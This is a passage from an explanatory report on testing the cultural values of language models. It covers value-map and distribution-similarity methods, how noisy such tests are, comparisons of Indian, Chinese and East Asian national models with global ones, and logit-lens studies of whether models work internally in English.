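The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced ten of the survey's questions to a map with two axes. The questions cover happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, the country's priorities and the qualities children should learn. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which give these less weight. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and environmental protection. Countries tend to become more secular and self-expressive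 as they grow richer and better educated. The World Values Survey association, which publishes the map, calls this an "emancipatory moral progression", so it is not neutral about which direction is better.

The other common instrument comes from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist. In *The concept of culture*, he describes starting from more than 100,000 questionnaires filled in by IBM employees in 40 countries. The current version scores six dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, uncertainty avoidance, masculinity, long-term orientation and indulgence. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) explains that this version has 24 questions, four for each dimension.

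Hofstede's scores are a weaker reference for testing models. They are based on answers from employees of one company, who don't represent their countries. Eriksson and Gerlach (2021) point out that the country scores come from the original questionnaire, not from the revised versions. A tester who compares a model's answers to the current questions with the published scores is therefore using results from two different questionnaires.

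### Placing a model on the map

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put the ten map questions to five of OpenAI's GPT models. They told each model to answer as "an average human being" and repeated the questions with slightly different descriptions, such as "a typical person". To make the answers comparable, they subtracted the survey's average from each one and divided by the survey's standard deviation. They then combined the ten results using the same weights as for people, which gave two scores, PC1 and PC2, and rescaled these to the map:

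- self-expression = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38
- secular-rational = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A model's distance from a country is the straight-line distance between their two points. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

The two axes capture only 39 percent of the variation in people's answers. Two models can therefore have the same position on both axes and still disagree on several of the ten questions, so a tester should also publish the answer to each question.

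### Comparing opinions question by question

A second method compares whole distributions of answers, so it takes account of disagreement within a country. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, used it to see whether models resemble Indians or Americans more. For each question, the survey gives the share of people who chose each option, and the model gives each option a probability. Let *p* and *q* be two such distributions, and let *m* be their average. Then:

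similarity = 1 − √(½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ ÷ mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ ÷ mᵢ))

The square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. Two further formulas show which of countries A and B the model is closer to:

- differential = similarity to A − similarity to B
- normalised differential = differential ÷ (1 − similarity of A and B)

Suppose a model has a similarity of 0.55 to India and 0.80 to the United States, and the two countries have a similarity of 0.50 to each other. The differential is 0.55 − 0.80 = −0.25. Dividing by 1 − 0.50 gives −0.50, so the model is closer to the United States by half the maximum possible difference.

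The normalised differential always lies between −1 and 1 because the Jensen-Shannon distance obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Let *a* and *b* be the model's distances from countries A and B, and *c* the distance between the countries. The differential is (1 − *a*) − (1 − *b*), or *b* − *a*. Since *b* can't exceed *a* + *c*, and *a* can't exceed *b* + *c*, the differential lies between −*c* and *c*. Dividing it by *c* gives the normalised form, which equals 1 if the model answers exactly as A does.

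When surveyed about military rule, 53 percent of people in India called it a good way to govern, compared with 17 percent in the United States. The similarity between the two countries' answers is about 0.48. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave "very bad" a probability of 99 percent. That was also the most common American answer, at 63 percent, but the model's similarity to the United States is only about 0.57 because its answers barely reflect the disagreement among Americans. Its similarity to India is about 0.22, so the normalised differential is about −0.67. A developer could reasonably decide not to correct this gap, because the measure only shows how closely a model resembles a population, and an assistant shouldn't necessarily be as favourable to military rule as the public is.

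A model can also have a mild differential yet resemble neither country. Google's Gemma 7B had an average differential of −0.11, but its similarity was only 0.23 to India and 0.34 to the United States. Indians' and Americans' answers were more similar to each other than the model's were to either. Agarwal and colleagues used only the 94 questions on which the two countries' similarity was 0.6 or less, partly because dividing by a number close to zero gives erratic results. The method requires the model's probabilities for each option, so they could not apply it to GPT-4o.

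### How much of a position is noise

A person who calls abortion unjustifiable will probably say the same to a brisk interviewer and a friendly one. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, checked whether models are as steady. They put the ten map questions to 12 models in 30 wordings, ten each in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. They also repeated one wording ten times to measure random variation. For each model and question, they calculated:

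noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across wordings) ÷ spread between models

For example, Mistral 7B's ratio on the importance of God, which the survey scores from 1 to 10, was (2.26 + 3.74) ÷ 1.90 = 3.16. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 model-question pairs with enough answers to calculate it. Adding the two kinds of noise overstates the total if they are independent. But the ratio still exceeds 1 in nearly a third of the pairs when the noise is combined using the square root of the summed squares, the usual formula for independent errors.

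The ratio divides by the spread between models, not between countries. Models give fairly similar answers, so their spread is small and the ratio is larger. A ratio above 1 means the question can't reliably distinguish that model from the others, but it may still distinguish the model from the population of Jordan.

Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 map units, about the distance between Finland and Taiwan on the map by Tao and colleagues. The comparison is approximate because Nguyen and Ahmad derived their axes from country averages, not individual answers. One small Qwen model moved by only 0.1 units. Larger models were not always steadier. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions, compared with two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

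The format of the questions also affects the results. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of the full text. Either change often shifted a model's average answer by more than countries typically differ. They also asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save lives in one country or another. It chose "no preference" every time that option was available, but appeared to rank nationalities when it was not.

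Some models give too few usable answers to be placed on the map. The Arabic model AceGPT gave no usable answer about national pride in any of the 30 wordings, and only 4 about the importance of God. When Nguyen and Ahmad filled in the missing pride answer with the middle of the scale, AceGPT landed near East Asia and Eastern Europe and far from any Arab country. They take this as evidence against the idea that local training data moves a model towards local values, but a position based partly on a made-up answer can't show where AceGPT belongs. They also counted any answer their program couldn't parse as a refusal, and they asked every question in English, so AceGPT might have done better in Arabic.

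The general Western lean holds despite these problems. All ten models that could be placed, including four Chinese ones, were in the self-expression half of the map. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) found a similar lean using 63 questions in 11 languages, so the lean doesn't depend on the ten map questions or on English. The ten models it tested gave fairly neutral answers on most subjects and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance. They most resembled the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, so "Western" is a loose description.

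Tests of values can't reliably give a model a precise position, because the position changes with the prompt. If a friendlier prompt moves a model by two units, a half-unit move towards Korea after local training is not good evidence that the training changed the model's values. Similarly, a claim that a model is "closest to Finland" needs evidence of how far its position moves with other prompts.

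### Asking in another language or naming a country

A test in one language with no country named measures only one of a model's possible sets of answers. Asking in the local language can change the answers, as Buyl and colleagues found for ratings of political figures, but it does not necessarily bring them closer to those of the people who speak the language. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared models' answers with survey answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Google's Gemma models matched the survey better as their command of a language improved, but the models from OpenAI and the American institute AI2 showed no consistent pattern.

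Naming a country in the prompt usually works better than changing the language. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that it brought answers closer to the survey, and that doing both was no better than naming the country in English. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (July 2026), Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues compared several ways of naming the country. They put 101 World Values Survey questions to four leading models in 13 combinations of language and country. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much closer to the survey the answers were with each of four local-language prompts than when the model was asked in English with no country named.

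| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | −0.005 | −0.010 | +0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from Jordan" | +0.007 | +0.018 | +0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from Jordan" | +0.031 | +0.019 | +0.059 | +0.020 |
| "How would someone from Jordan answer?" | +0.073 | +0.019 | +0.075 | +0.034 |

Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction reduced its distance from the survey by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. The distance can't fall to zero, because the model gives one answer and people disagree. If 60 percent of a country says yes and 40 percent says no, even the best answer, "yes", leaves a distance of 0.4. Gemini improved slightly more, but its result is less reliable because it gave a usable answer to only 79 percent of the questions, compared with 97 percent for GPT-5.4.

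Models do best where a country differs from the English-speaking world in well-known ways. The gains were largest on religion and often large for Jordan, Egypt, India and China. Answers about trust in institutions improved much less. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the high trust that Chinese people report in theirs.

Naming a country can also move a model's answers farther from that country's. Tao and colleagues found that it reduced GPT-4o's distance from Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36 but increased its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43. It reduced the distance for 71 percent of the 107 countries and territories. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), every model that answered for France moved closer to the United States. A country instruction therefore needs testing for each country and model.

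Khan and colleagues are more sceptical of such prompts. Even when the prompt included automatically chosen examples of human answers, the models' answers were nearly twice as far from those of real countries as the countries' answers were from one another. Part of that gap probably comes from comparing a model's single answers with national averages, which lie close together because averaging removes disagreement within each country.

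### Whether a prompt can replace a national model

A Jordanian model may seem unnecessary, at least for values, if a global model can answer for Jordan when prompted. A prompt costs almost nothing, and anyone can change it the same day. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested smaller local models, and none predicted local answers as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini. In Arabic, Jais 2's answers moved slightly away from the survey's (−0.022), while those of the four global models moved towards them by 0.036 to 0.121. A Russian model from Yandex gained 0.010, while GPT-5.4 gained 0.081.

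These scores measure only how far a prompt moves a model from its own English answers, and a local model whose answers already suited its country would have little room to improve. The local models were also much smaller. The comparison therefore doesn't show which model gives more suitable answers when the prompt doesn't mention a country.

Supporters of national models reply that this is the usual situation, since someone asking about a loan to a cousin seldom mentions their nationality or asks for a forecast of national opinion. In the writing experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-4o provided automatic suggestions without any instruction about the participants' country, and it suggested Christmas to Indian participants who were writing about their favourite festival.

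The reply is strong for people who use a global chatbot directly, but weaker for a ministry or bank, which can put the country into the standing instructions its assistant receives with every request. It is hard to decide what those instructions should say, however. Just stating the user's country had little effect in the July test. Asking for a prediction worked better for most models, but it mainly tests cultural knowledge, and telling the model to act on its prediction would give every user the majority's view.

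A national project that promises distinct values should show that its model, without special instructions, gives more suitable advice than a good global model that has them. If it doesn't, giving the global model a paragraph of instructions would achieve as much on values.

### What makes a test worth trusting

Testers should first measure the noise in their test by putting every question in several wordings and at least two tones, varying the order of the options and repeating each version. They should publish the range of results and ignore differences that fall within it. Khan and colleagues also recommend registering the plan before running the test, as many social scientists do. Otherwise a developer can try dozens of prompts and report only the one that makes the model look most local.

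The questions should keep the survey's wording and offer a neutral answer wherever the survey does. Nguyen and Ahmad at first rephrased the question about God because AceGPT would not answer the original. The rephrased question was the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. Restoring the survey's wording reduced the ratio to 0.95. The results should list refusals in a separate column, because leaving them out hides the subjects people disagree about most.

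The test should also cover every subject on which the developer claims a difference. When Khan and colleagues grouped countries by only one or two of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six little better than chance. A model that agrees with Indonesians about religion may not agree with them about authority or money.

For each subject, the report should show how closely the model's answers match those of people in the target country, the United States and at least one neighbouring country. Breaking the survey answers down by age, religion and region would show whose views the model is closest to. As in a test of knowledge, the base model it was built from and the best global model should answer the same questions, but with and without the country named.

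Even a steady result on a questionnaire is weak evidence of the advice a model will give. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) observes that a model may endorse hierarchy in a survey and still write a blunt work email, and the Re3Culture study found only a weak link between questionnaire answers and concrete judgments. *Evaluating the cultural alignment of multilingual LLMs in typical Japanese workplace scenarios* tested advice more directly. It gave five models five workplace situations for each of Hofstede's dimensions and collected people's ratings of the replies in 1,718 sessions. A national project could do the same with requests about marriage, debt and the care of parents, and report the ratings from each group in the country separately.

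## What value tests have found in national models

The fullest test of whether national models share their country's values comes from India. In 2026 Agarwal and colleagues expanded their study to 12 models and compared their answers with surveys of Indians and Americans. Six are designed for Indian users, and the other six, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, aren't aimed at any particular country. The largest Indian model in the study is Sarvam-M. The study doesn't cover the models that Sarvam AI trained from scratch and released in 2026.

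### Between India and the United States

On the Inglehart-Welzel map, which is based on ten questions, India was closer to the United States than to any of the six Indian models when the models got no instructions about whom to represent. Aryabhatta resembled India on traditional values but not on self-expression, and Gajendra did the opposite. Sarvam-M came closest of the six, and with some prompts it was closer to India than the United States was. Its base model, Mistral 3.1, was even closer, so Sarvam's training does not explain the resemblance.

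Telling the models to answer as an average person in India moved the global models' answers about 20 percent closer to Indian answers, but the Indian models' answers only 6 percent closer. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that regional training may have made the Indian models more rigid. The Indian models may also be worse at following instructions.

The table shows how closely each model's answers to the study's 94 opinion questions matched those of Indians and Americans, where 1 would be a perfect match. Where the study also tested the base model, its score comes before the arrow.

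| Indian model | Base model | Similarity to India | Similarity to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M 24B | Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 |
| Aryabhatta 8B | Gemma 7B | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 |
| Airavata 7B | Llama 2 7B | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 |
| Gajendra 7B | Llama 2 7B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 |
| Nanda 10B | Not compared | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Krutrim-2 12B | Apparently none | 0.35 | 0.46 |

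Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2 and Nanda leaned significantly towards American opinion, while the other three models were close to neutral. Sarvam-M's lean was 22 percent of the maximum possible, more than its base model's. Krutrim-2 leaned about as far, although its Indian developer seems to have trained it from scratch. The study concludes that Indian models in general align more closely with American culture, but that is too strong for this test, since only three of the six did. But no model leaned significantly towards India when asked in English. When asked in Hindi, Aryabhatta and Gajendra did, by 7 and 4 percent of the maximum.

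For all four models whose base models were also tested, answers became more similar to Indian opinion after the Indian training. They also became more similar to American opinion, which would be unexpected if the training had taught the models Indian values.

### Why a neutral score can mislead

A model can become more similar to both populations just by spreading its probability over more answers. People disagree, so a model that does this resembles most populations better than one that puts 99 percent on a single answer. The question on military rule is an extreme case. A model that gave all five options the same probability would have a similarity of about 0.86 to India and 0.54 to the United States, so it would look strongly Indian even though it favored no answer.

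The etiquette questions in the same study suggest that something like this happened. They describe 29 situations in India and ask whether someone behaved acceptably. In the easiest version, the prompt states the relevant rule, for example that people avoid eating with the left hand, so a model only has to apply it. Random guessing would score 33 percent. Gajendra scored 39 percent, Airavata 41 and Aryabhatta 42, so the three neutral models could hardly do the task.

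The same pattern appears across all 11 models with opinion scores. Six of them, including Sarvam-M and Krutrim-2, answered at least 63 percent of these easy questions correctly, and all six were more similar to Americans than to Indians, by 0.09 to 0.14. The other five answered 43 percent or less correctly, and their differences ranged from 0.07 towards Americans to 0.02 towards Indians. Eleven models are too few to be conclusive, but a developer whose model scores as neutral should check that it understood the questions before calling it balanced.

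### Manners and writing

Indian training did not reliably add knowledge of Indian customs either. On 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian culture, Gajendra scored 12.5 points below its base model and Airavata 5.6 below, while Aryabhatta gained 2.6. Each question is worth 2.2 points, so only Gajendra's loss is large. The study reports all three changes as statistically significant, but it seems to count 120 repetitions of each question as separate evidence.

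Sarvam-M's result on etiquette is more worrying. When the prompt named India but didn't state the rule, Mistral 3.1 judged 61 percent of the situations correctly and Sarvam-M 35 percent, barely better than guessing. In one situation, a guest passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians find disrespectful. Sarvam-M called this acceptable, while Mistral called it unacceptable. The gap between the models is seven or eight situations out of 29, so it is probably not due to chance. The study compared finished assistants, so the gap could come from Sarvam's instruction tuning as easily as from its Indian text.

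Agarwal and colleagues used a writing experiment instead of a questionnaire. They had 115 Indians write short texts about a favourite festival, food and public figure, plus an email asking their boss for a holiday. Some wrote unaided, and others received automatic suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Essays written with Sarvam-M were slightly more similar to the unaided ones (0.575) than those written with GPT-4o (0.559).

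Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali as the festival, where GPT-4o had suggested Christmas. But 92 percent of its first suggestions for food and public figures were not Indian, such as pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. When one participant chose Indian Independence Day, the model suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on the Fourth of July. When the standing instructions said that the user was Indian, every first suggestion was Indian, but the descriptions still read like a tourist brochure, with phrases like "spices that tell a story". A short instruction therefore made the suggestions Indian more reliably than Sarvam's training had, though neither changed the tone much.

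Leading global models don't reflect local values by default. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, a Claude model and a Gemini model on ten personal dilemmas for users in ten countries, and compared their advice with the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the population. The gap was 0.82 points for India and 1.85 for Nigeria, and it was widest in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles.

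Japan was the exception. The models there were 0.43 points less individualist than the people, because they reflected a traditional picture of the country that current survey answers don't support. Training a Japanese model to sound more traditional would make this error worse.

### Whether Chinese models have Chinese values

China is a good place to test whether a developer's nationality affects a model's values, because its companies have plenty of money, staff and local text. Two studies reached opposite conclusions.

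In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) concluded that American and Chinese models reflect the values of their countries. They asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from the debating site Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". Each statement had a score on one or more of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. Agreeing with a ban on unpaid internships, for example, counted as rejecting unequal power. The American models mostly agreed with that statement, and the Chinese models disagreed.

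The headline comparison uses only the statements on which the two groups gave different answers, so it doesn't show how often they agreed. It also exaggerates the contrast, because when one group agrees with a statement and the other disagrees, they get equal and opposite scores. Two groups that differed on five statements out of a hundred could look like opposites.

Negru and colleagues also published each model's average scores on all the relevant statements, which allow a fairer test. If nationality shaped the answers, models from the same country should have similar scores. The table uses these averages to show the straight-line distance between each pair of models across the six dimensions.

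| Pair | Origin | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 | US and China | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5 | US and China | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 | US and China | 1.17 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 | US and China | 1.59 | 1.19 |
| GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 | Both US | 1.34 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 | Both China | 1.43 | 1.15 |

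In this data, individual models differ widely but don't clearly group by country. In English, the models form two pairs, each with one American and one Chinese model. In Chinese, Llama and DeepSeek are still the closest, and Qwen is far from the others. The result is the same when each model answers in its developer's language, as in the study's main comparison. Llama in English and DeepSeek in Chinese are 0.33 apart, while the two Chinese models are 1.15 apart.

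Negru and colleagues note that Qwen fits the Chinese profile well, while DeepSeek departs from it on several dimensions. They suggest that the two models may capture different sides of Chinese culture, or that DeepSeek's developers had international users in mind. Two models per country are too few to establish a national pattern when one fits the profile and the other doesn't. The scores are also uncertain because the four tested models had helped to label the statements and no Chinese speaker checked the translations.

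*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of individual people. The models answered a questionnaire on moral foundations, such as loyalty and purity, and 19 World Values Survey questions on whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty can be justified. Five models refused some of the World Values Survey questions, which left eight Chinese and seven American models for that comparison.

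All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the survey questions, where similarity could range from −1 to 1, American models were closer to Americans by about 0.32 and Chinese models by about 0.29, which is roughly a tenth less. Asking in a population's language or naming its nationality had a small effect, though a larger one than the model's origin.

The survey questions are better evidence here than the moral questionnaire, which separates Chinese and American respondents poorly. Even the average Chinese answers to the questionnaire were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's answers.

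The study by Haslett and colleagues is stronger because it tests more models and compares them with real people. But it leaves out political systems, the subject on which Chinese models differ most, because the survey has no Chinese answers on that subject. Buyl and colleagues found that Chinese and American models describe political figures differently. The two findings are compatible, because Chinese law makes developers train their models on questions about the state, but they have no comparable obligation to make a model judge divorce as people in Henan do.

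### Current models in East Asia and Singapore

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) includes newer national models and presents the Re3Culture dataset. The team recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in two value questionnaires and then picked realistic questions they considered important and distinctive in their culture. For each question, they ranked the values that mattered and wrote an answer, once for themselves and once as they thought their community would expect.

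The national and regional models were LLM-jp-4 and GPT-OSS-Swallow from Japan, EXAONE 4.5 and A.X 4.0 Light from South Korea, and the Qwen-based SEA-LION 4.5 from Singapore. Yao and colleagues compared them with general models such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and with versions of an Alibaba model they had tuned for single countries. They measured how far each model's values were from those of all participants in a country, and did the same for random subsets of the participants.

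Every kind of model was further from the community than random subsets of its members were. Telling a model to answer as a member of the culture brought both regional and general models closer, but a substantial gap remained. The study does not conclude that the regional models did better. The subsets are a demanding standard because the people in them also belong to the full group, so a fresh sample of Koreans would not match it as closely.

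The models' simulated citizens disagreed with one another less than real ones do, and mostly resembled people aged 18 to 44 more than older people. They were also closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants themselves valued. A model that simulates Koreans well may therefore be reproducing the public image of Korea, as the global models did with Japan.

National averages also hide large differences among people in the same country. In the human data, Yao and colleagues found that the typical distance between value profiles was 0.306 between groups within a country, such as young and old, and 0.354 between countries. Part of the within-country distance is probably due to chance, because each country had only about 150 participants, and dividing them by age or ethnicity leaves small groups. Still, a Korean model tuned to the views of people in their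 twenties could be almost as far from the views of older Koreans as from those of people in another country.

Questionnaires poorly predicted which values people put first in concrete cases. Each participant's questionnaire gave a ranking of ten broad values, such as conformity, security and self-direction. When two of these values competed in a realistic question, the ranking predicted the person's choice only about 53 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Priorities depended on the subject. On average, people put conformity ahead of self-direction in questions of law and rights, but put self-direction far ahead in personal life choices.

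GPT-5.4 sorted the participants' values into the ten categories, and any errors it made would have moved the figure closer to 50 percent. The result also concerns individuals, and a questionnaire may predict the difference between two countries better than it predicts one person's choice.

### Training that did shift the answers

Several studies have deliberately changed a model's expressed values, usually with very little data. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, and two foreign models how important God is on a scale from 1 to 10. Each model answered for 63 groups of people, defined by country, sex, age and education. The study used Slovakia in place of Poland because the World Values Survey had no recent Polish data.

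None of the three models did best on its home country. Alibaba's Qwen3 4B did worst on Chinese people, mostly answering 7 or 8 for them when 52 percent of Chinese respondents chose 1. Bielik matched Slovaks' answers somewhat better than Americans', with errors of 0.249 and 0.288 on a scale from 0 to 1. It matched Chinese answers best of all, but these are easier to match because they cluster at one end of the response scale.

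Czolgowski and Iyasele then trained Bielik on the answers that the five groups it represented worst, all of them American, most often gave to 236 survey questions unrelated to religion. The training used 1,180 examples and took under 14 minutes on one processor. Bielik's error on the question about God fell for all five groups, by an average of 16.8 percent. Because the training left out religion, the improvement must have come from the answers about politics, money and family.

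After the training, however, the five groups that Bielik represented worst were all older Chinese people. The training had moved the model's answers closer to those of some groups and further from those of others. The result covers only one survey question, and the training made a Polish model better at representing Americans, so it shows how easily answers shift rather than how to make a model Polish.

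Yao and colleagues used similarly small training sets for their 22 country-specific versions of Qwen3.5 27B, ranging from 222 survey answers to 2,060 synthetic questions and answers. Even when instructed to play a member of the culture, these versions remained further from the participants than random subsets did. The survey-based sets also kept only the most common answer to each question, so the models trained on them were not trained on minority answers.

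More data has not guaranteed success. Muthugala and colleagues got uneven results in Sri Lanka, and because they combined their scenarios with general Sinhala instructions, some of the gain in the model that improved may have come from better Sinhala. Waight and colleagues produced a much clearer shift, towards the Chinese government, with a few thousand news articles, probably because all of the articles were slanted the same way on one subject.

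The content of training examples seems to matter more than their language. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe a study by Jinnai in which a model trained on examples of Japanese moral norms written in English did better on Japanese morality than one trained on examples of Western norms written in Japanese. This strengthens the case against translating instruction data on personal matters.

### Which explanation fits best

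The base model explains some of the results. Sarvam-M's position near India on the map came from Mistral, its base model, and a developer who hadn't tested Mistral would have credited the Indian training. But the base doesn't fully determine a model's answers, since 1,180 examples were enough to shift Bielik's. Krutrim-2 also leaned towards American opinion, though it apparently had no foreign base.

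Agarwal and colleagues mainly blame scarce local text. Western internet users wrote most of the web pages used in pretraining, and a small amount of translated Hindi can't offset them. This explanation fits Krutrim-2 but fits the Chinese models less well, because Chinese developers have plenty of Chinese text and their models still judged divorce and euthanasia more like Americans. Distinct values may require a lot of local text, but that alone doesn't seem to be enough.

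Instruction and preference training explain more. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite Rozado's finding that most modern assistants lean left politically, while the same models are fairly neutral before assistant training. Negru and colleagues also consider this training the more likely source of a model's values. If so, shared examples and teacher models would explain why models from different countries resemble one another. Gajendra, Airavata and Nanda all learned from examples machine-translated from English.

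Preference training may also teach a model less about the judges' values than developers expect. Yao and colleagues examined 775 conversations on values or controversial subjects in which people explained why they preferred some answers to others. Only 11.4 percent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness. A project that pays local judges just to pick the better answer will mostly teach its model to be helpful. To pass on values, it should also ask the judges which considerations ought to come first, as Yao and colleagues did.

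Small size explains why some Indian models failed the etiquette questions, but not the American lean, which also appears in GPT-5.4 and in Chinese models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Agarwal and colleagues' comparisons between Indian models and base models of about the same size also suggest that size isn't the cause of the lean.

Faulty tests explain some of the individual results, including the neutral scores of the weaker Indian models and the apparent national pattern in the debate statements. They may also hide real differences, because a survey question may not show how a model responds to a family quarrel. But faulty tests are unlikely to explain the overall lean, because it appears in opinion surveys, personal dilemmas and Sarvam-M's suggestions to Indian writers.

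The instruction data is therefore the most likely main cause, followed by the pretraining text. It is also cheaper to test, because a team can retune an existing model on locally written examples in a day or two, while testing the pretraining text means repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage.

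## Checking whether the model works internally in English

Models made in India and China show the same Western lean in value tests as American ones. A popular explanation is that they work internally in English, translating a Hindi question into English, working out the answer and translating it back, and that they pick up American assumptions in the process. Researchers can check whether a model's intermediate computations resemble English, but they need separate evidence to tell whether those computations introduce American values.

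### Reading a word from the middle of a model

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer calculates an adjustment from that list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's list. Researchers call the list after a given layer a hidden state. The largest Llama 2 model has 80 layers, and each hidden state contains 8,192 numbers.

After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state *h* with a stored vector *u* for every token in its vocabulary. It multiplies the matching numbers, adds them up and converts the totals into probabilities:

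- score of a token = *u* · *h*
- probability of a token = e^score ÷ the sum of e^score over all tokens

Hidden states have the same length after every layer, so a researcher can apply this final step early, for example after layer 50, to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. This technique, called the logit lens, is one kind of probe, a tool for estimating what a hidden state represents. A model's latent language is the language that its intermediate states appear closest to, according to a probe.

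In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by the French word *fleur*. The model correctly answered 花. In its middle layers, however, the most probable word was "flower", although neither the question nor the answer was in English. The same thing happened across 139 Chinese words, and when the answers were in German, French or Russian.

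In the largest model, the first 40 layers spread the probability almost evenly over all 32,000 tokens. The English word was more probable than the Chinese word from layer 41 to layer 70, and this reversed in the last ten layers.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They did not conclude that the model translates into English, because most of a middle-layer hidden state has no bearing on the next word and so can't be read with the logit lens.

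A made-up example with three numbers shows how this can happen. The first number stands for the idea of a flower. The second stands for the language and is negative for English and positive for Chinese. The third holds other information that doesn't affect the next word.

- "flower": (1.5, −1, 0)
- 花: (0.8, 1, 0)
- hidden state in a middle layer: (2, 0, 5)

"Flower" scores 2 × 1.5 = 3.0 and 花 scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, which makes the English word about four times as probable (e^1.4). The hidden state's language number is zero, so the gap comes only from the English word's stronger link to the concept, as one would expect after training on so much English. If the last layers raise the language number to 2, the scores become 1.0 and 3.6, and the model answers in Chinese.

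### What changes with the training data

If the English phase comes from the training data, it should be weaker in models trained on more of another language. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 with Swallow, a version of Llama 2 trained further on Japanese, and with LLM-jp, whose training text was half Japanese and half English. All three models had 13 billion parameters. The test used 166 words in four languages.

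When the output was Japanese, Llama 2's middle layers used English, Swallow's used a mixture of English and Japanese, and LLM-jp's used mainly Japanese. Neither Japanese model had a separate latent language for Chinese or French. LLM-jp's middle layers leaned towards Japanese when the output was Chinese and towards English when it was French. Swallow's used both languages, but English more.

Part of the difference between Llama 2 and Swallow may come from the tokeniser. Zhong and colleagues calculated a word's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Because Llama 2 spells many Japanese characters in bytes, a two-character word can take six tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.8, the word gets only 0.8⁶, or 0.26. Swallow has single tokens for many such words, so with the same probability per token, the word would get 0.8. Wendler and colleagues also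 found a weaker detour through English where a language had its own tokens.

The same trend appears in newer models. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, had models translate between non-English languages. Llama 2 7B still gave English words a fairly high probability in many layers. The English signal was weaker in Aya 23, a multilingual model from Cohere, and weakest in Switzerland's Apertus, where the target language also appeared in earlier layers.

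Models can also develop an internal representation shared across languages without training on any English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on mixtures that were between 20 and 90 percent English, and one on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They identified internal features, which are recurring patterns of activity, and counted how often each occurred in each language. Features in the middle layers responded to several languages, while those near the start and end were more specific to individual languages. The pattern was the same in the model trained without English. These models had only about 178 million parameters, but the result suggests that sharing features is a normal way for models to handle several languages, and that the dominance of English in training data mainly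 affects which words lie closest to the shared concepts.

### How much of the effect comes from the probe

Researchers never observe a latent language directly, and different probes can give different answers for the same hidden state. Bayazit and colleagues tested this with up to 12 models and 27 languages. Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

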